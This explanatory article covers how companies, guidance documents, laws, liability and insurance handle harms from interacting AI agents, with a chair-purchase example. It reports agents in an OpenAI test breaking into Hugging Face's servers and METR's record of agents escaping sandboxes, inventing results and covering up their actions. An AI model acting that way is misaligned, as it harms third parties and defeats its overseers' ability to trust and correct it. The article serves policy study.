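In July, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which had no say in which safeguards OpenAI switched on. Hugging Face's own precautions helped it detect the attack but couldn't have stopped the test. Some people think that contracts, existing law and self-interest will make each organisation careful enough. Others want common rules that bind everyone, because a careful company can still be harmed by another organisation's agents.

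### Measures a company can and cannot take alone

Reid and colleagues sort safety measures by who can put them in place, which depends on whether one organisation, several or none governs the agents.

The chair-buying company can keep its bank details from its own negotiating agent without asking anyone. The agent uses a placeholder for the account number, and a separate program inserts the real number only into messages and fields the company has approved. A seller's agent might then get the negotiating agent to reveal all the information it has and still not obtain the account number.

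A reliable record of the whole purchase needs the seller's cooperation. Each company can log what its own agents did, but an investigator may be unable to match the two logs. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace require every participant to sign its own records and add them to a shared log that reveals any tampering. A signature commits the company to one version of events, so the company can't quietly change its account once a dispute begins, but it doesn't prove that the recorded action took place.

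Nobody can yet withdraw a dangerous tool from every agent that uses it. Suppose thousands of agents have downloaded a program for comparing furniture prices, and someone finds a hidden instruction in it. Each registry that offers the program can delete its own copy but cannot make the others do the same. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the registry operators together to arrange a coordinated withdrawal.

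A company can use contracts to influence safety measures that its suppliers control. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to cover security, performance and data protection in their contracts with suppliers of agents. It also advises them to ask for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and a log of the tools it used. If the supplier refuses, the company can choose another product or give the agent a narrower job.

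The drug company MSD, one of the framework's case studies, uses agents built into other firms' software. By default, MSD confines each agent to the product it came with, because the vendor may not have tested it across several products. With 75,000 employees, MSD can insist on such terms more easily than a small firm can. A contract also doesn't bind an agent whose owner never signed it.

### What official guidance asks for

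Three documents from 2026 advise organisations on agents that work together. All three are recommendations, and none creates a legal duty.

| Document | Identity and delegation | Testing agents together | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Each agent has its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, person or department | Warns that testing is harder when another organisation's agents are involved | The deploying organisation stays accountable, and contracts divide duties with suppliers |
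| Five Eyes guidance | A registry lists permitted agents, and delegations expire and leave a record | Developers test agents with and without other agents present | Written policies say who is legally accountable and who owns each risk |
| Companion report to the Singapore Consensus | Agents have unique identifiers, and logs record who delegated to whom | Deployers test for failures that appear only when agents interact | Developers, deployers and cloud platforms each have their own duties |

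IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. After feedback from more than 60 companies, it added a discussion of multi-agent risks. One is agent sprawl, in which agents multiply across a company without central management. Another is conflict, as when a customer service agent offers refunds and an agent that protects revenue blocks them. IMDA says that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which describes the January version, following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

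The strictest advice comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), released on 1 May with the US agency CISA (2026) and the other partners, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests that companies check whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process before giving it to an agent.

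The agencies want a single audit log of all exchanges between agents that work together. They describe a case in which nobody can trace a wrong payment to one agent or design choice because the logs are fragmented, even though a single organisation might own all the agents. The agencies would also require several agents to approve any action with moderate stakes, and a person to approve high-stakes actions as well. Agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes approval by several agents a weaker check.

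The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes multi-agent stability one of its ten principles. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate and share information, and work out how errors could spread. Deployers should keep within those rules and test the agents together, even if each has passed its own tests. Organisations whose systems share models, tools or infrastructure should test across those systems. This last duty will probably be the hardest to carry out, because several organisations share it and each can wait for another to start. Casper and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say that practice is least mature for multi-agent systems and their supply chains.

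Recommendations can still have some legal effect. A buyer can write them into a contract, and a court might use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It regulates the general-purpose models they run on, and it regulates AI systems according to their use. For example, an agent that screens job applicants is normally high-risk, while one that buys chairs is not.

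The main US state laws on frontier AI apply to the companies that develop the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
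| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Originally due in August 2026, with a later date proposed |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
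| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Not yet in force |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk AI systems, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. A company with agents in these fields should check which date currently applies. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

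The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to covering interactions between agents. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Both articles place duties on the providers of individual systems, so nobody is responsible for a group of interacting agents. The Act also requires systems that talk to people to disclose that they are AI, but it doesn't require them to disclose this to other agents.

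California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't treat interactions between agents as a separate kind of incident. SB 53's definition of an incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Thousands of small losses from agents that misunderstood each other would probably not count as incidents.

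### A late delivery and three reasonable agents

Suppose the company needs its 200 chairs for an event on Friday evening, and three companies' agents arrange the order:

1. The buyer's negotiating agent asks for "delivery by Friday".
2. The seller's agent agrees. At its company, "delivery" means the moment when goods leave the warehouse.
3. A freight company's agent books the cheapest service that collects the chairs on Friday.

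The chairs arrive on Tuesday, and the buyer has spent $3,000 on renting replacements. Each agent acted sensibly on the information it had. To recover the money, the buyer would normally have to show that another company broke a promise or was careless, and that this caused the loss. The seller can say it kept its promise as it understood it, and the freight company can say it did exactly what the seller ordered.

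Ordinary law can deal with part of this, since courts have long decided what unclear words in contracts mean. The dispute is harder to resolve if the buyer blames the company that trained the seller's model, with which the buyer has no contract, or if the three companies' logs don't match. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds no settled way to divide liability among the companies that build, supply and use agents.

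The simplest proposal is to hold the deployer liable. The deployer chooses the agent, sets its permissions and benefits from its work, and the injured party can usually identify it. IMDA's framework treats accountability similarly. But the late delivery involves three deployers, so the rule doesn't determine which of them should pay. A deployer also can't see inside the model it uses.

Developer liability would put the cost of a flaw on the company that can correct it for all its customers at once. If one model misreads "delivery" in thousands of orders, retraining it may be cheaper than having every customer add a check. But the developer doesn't choose the agent's permissions or know what each customer means by "delivery". It could have to pay for losses caused by careless customers and charge careful customers more to cover them.

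A marketplace can see both sides of a sale, so it could define "delivery" for everyone and keep the shared log. Making it liable would give it a strong reason to do both, but might also lead it to exclude small sellers. The rule wouldn't cover purchases that agents arrange directly over the open internet.

How a court divides the loss affects who tries to prevent it. Suppose this misunderstanding happens once in 1,000 orders and costs $3,000 each time, an average of $3 per order. Asking both sides to confirm the arrival date would prevent it and cost $1.50 per order. A company that bears the whole loss will pay for the check. If the court splits the loss equally, each of the three companies expects to lose only $1 per order, so none has a reason to pay $1.50 alone. They could agree to pay 50 cents each, but companies that don't know each other may have no such agreement. This is a reason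 to make one company fully liable, preferably the one that can prevent the loss most cheaply, and let it recover some of the cost from the others by contract.

A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, takes a step in this direction. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies. But only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so it would not help a business recover the $3,000.

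### Why insurance is difficult

Insurance could pay the buyer without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. An insurer could charge companies less if they kept good logs or required approval for large orders, which would reward care without a detailed law. Casper and colleagues think that insurance and liability could encourage safer practices, but say that methods for pricing agents' failures and deciding who caused them are still at an early stage.

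Insurance is harder to price when many companies use the same AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10,000 loss. It expects 100 claims a year, totaling $1 million, so a premium of $100 per company covers the average. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will be between about 80 and 120 in most years. But if all the companies use the same model and a single flaw affects them all, the insurer might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. The average annual loss is the same, but the insurer would need far more money in reserve.

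The insurer could limit how many customers it covers who rely on the same model, or exclude failures that affect many customers at once. Such an exclusion would leave companies uninsured against some of the failures that worry researchers most.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The claim has not been tested in court, so it does not establish what the law requires.

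The warnings OpenAI's staff received on 27 June and 5 July seem likely to matter, since they suggest the company could have expected further trouble. OpenAI could reply that the agents used previously unknown software flaws, and that it could not have foreseen this particular attack. A ruling might clarify how specific a warning has to be before a company must stop its agents.

The case is less useful for deciding how to divide a loss between companies. OpenAI both developed the models and ran the agents, so the court does not have to choose between a developer and a deployer. The late delivery raises a different problem, because nobody received a warning and no agent broke into anything.

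### Independent investigations and near misses

People usually sue after serious harm, to establish who is to blame. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of these, agents escaped from sandboxes, invented results or tried to cover up what they had done.

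A full investigation would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents colluded, and how their reasoning changed during the incident. It would then look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. The investigators would need to:

- run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts and interview staff
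- search the training data for similar incidents

For a still deeper study, investigators could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that all this could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower investigation. The outside investigation of the July incident was closer to this narrower kind.

Near misses, in which something goes wrong without causing serious harm, give companies more chances to learn. If OpenAI had shared what its staff saw of the agents' message board in May, other organisations might have checked their own tests. The reporting laws would probably not have required OpenAI to do this, because they mainly cover serious harm or catastrophic risk. Reid and colleagues propose that companies in a shared marketplace agree to report incidents to each other, since a failure that begins with one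 company's agent may cause damage at another company.

Companies have good reasons to keep near misses quiet, because a report can help attackers, embarrass the company or become evidence in a lawsuit. California's suit may also make other developers more cautious about what they publish. US aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially, with some protection from penalties. A similar scheme for agents could protect near-miss reports that companies file promptly, while leaving the companies liable for the harm they cause.

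### Whether to make rules now

One argument against early rules is that nobody yet knows how to test much of what a law might require. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write that the results of agent evaluations can change with small differences in wording and that the evaluations capture only some real conditions, which can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A compulsory safety certificate might therefore be expensive and provide little evidence that a system is safe. A law could also require a technical standard that soon becomes outdated or that ties companies to a single vendor. Mohanty expects existing regulation to deal with many of the risks and recommends that leading laboratories and large deployers make voluntary commitments that outsiders verify.

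Supporters of binding rules reply that companies often fail to use methods that already work. Casper and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and call for stronger incentives and accountability. The July incidents at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute support this argument, because even organisations with expert staff did not use known safeguards.

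The strongest objections are to rules about how to design or certify agents. They apply much less to duties to keep logs, name a responsible company and report incidents, because these duties don't depend on knowing which design is safest. Complying would still cost money, and a small company might need simpler requirements than a large developer.

Independent reviewers could test the two positions on a sample of incidents involving more than one organisation's agents. They would ask whether the injured company in each case could have prevented its loss at a reasonable cost, using only measures under its own control. If the answer was usually yes, better guidance and ordinary liability might be enough. The case for common rules would be much stronger if careful companies kept losing money because of other organisations' agents, or if no one could trace the cause because the logs didn't match.

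A second test could compare marketplaces that require shared logs and confirmed terms with similar ones that leave these to each trader. Lower losses and quicker settlements where they are required would support common rules, unless the costs drove away honest sellers or traders in the other marketplaces adopted the same practices on their own. Both tests need incident records that companies now rarely publish, which is a reason to require reporting first, even for people who doubt that other rules are necessary.
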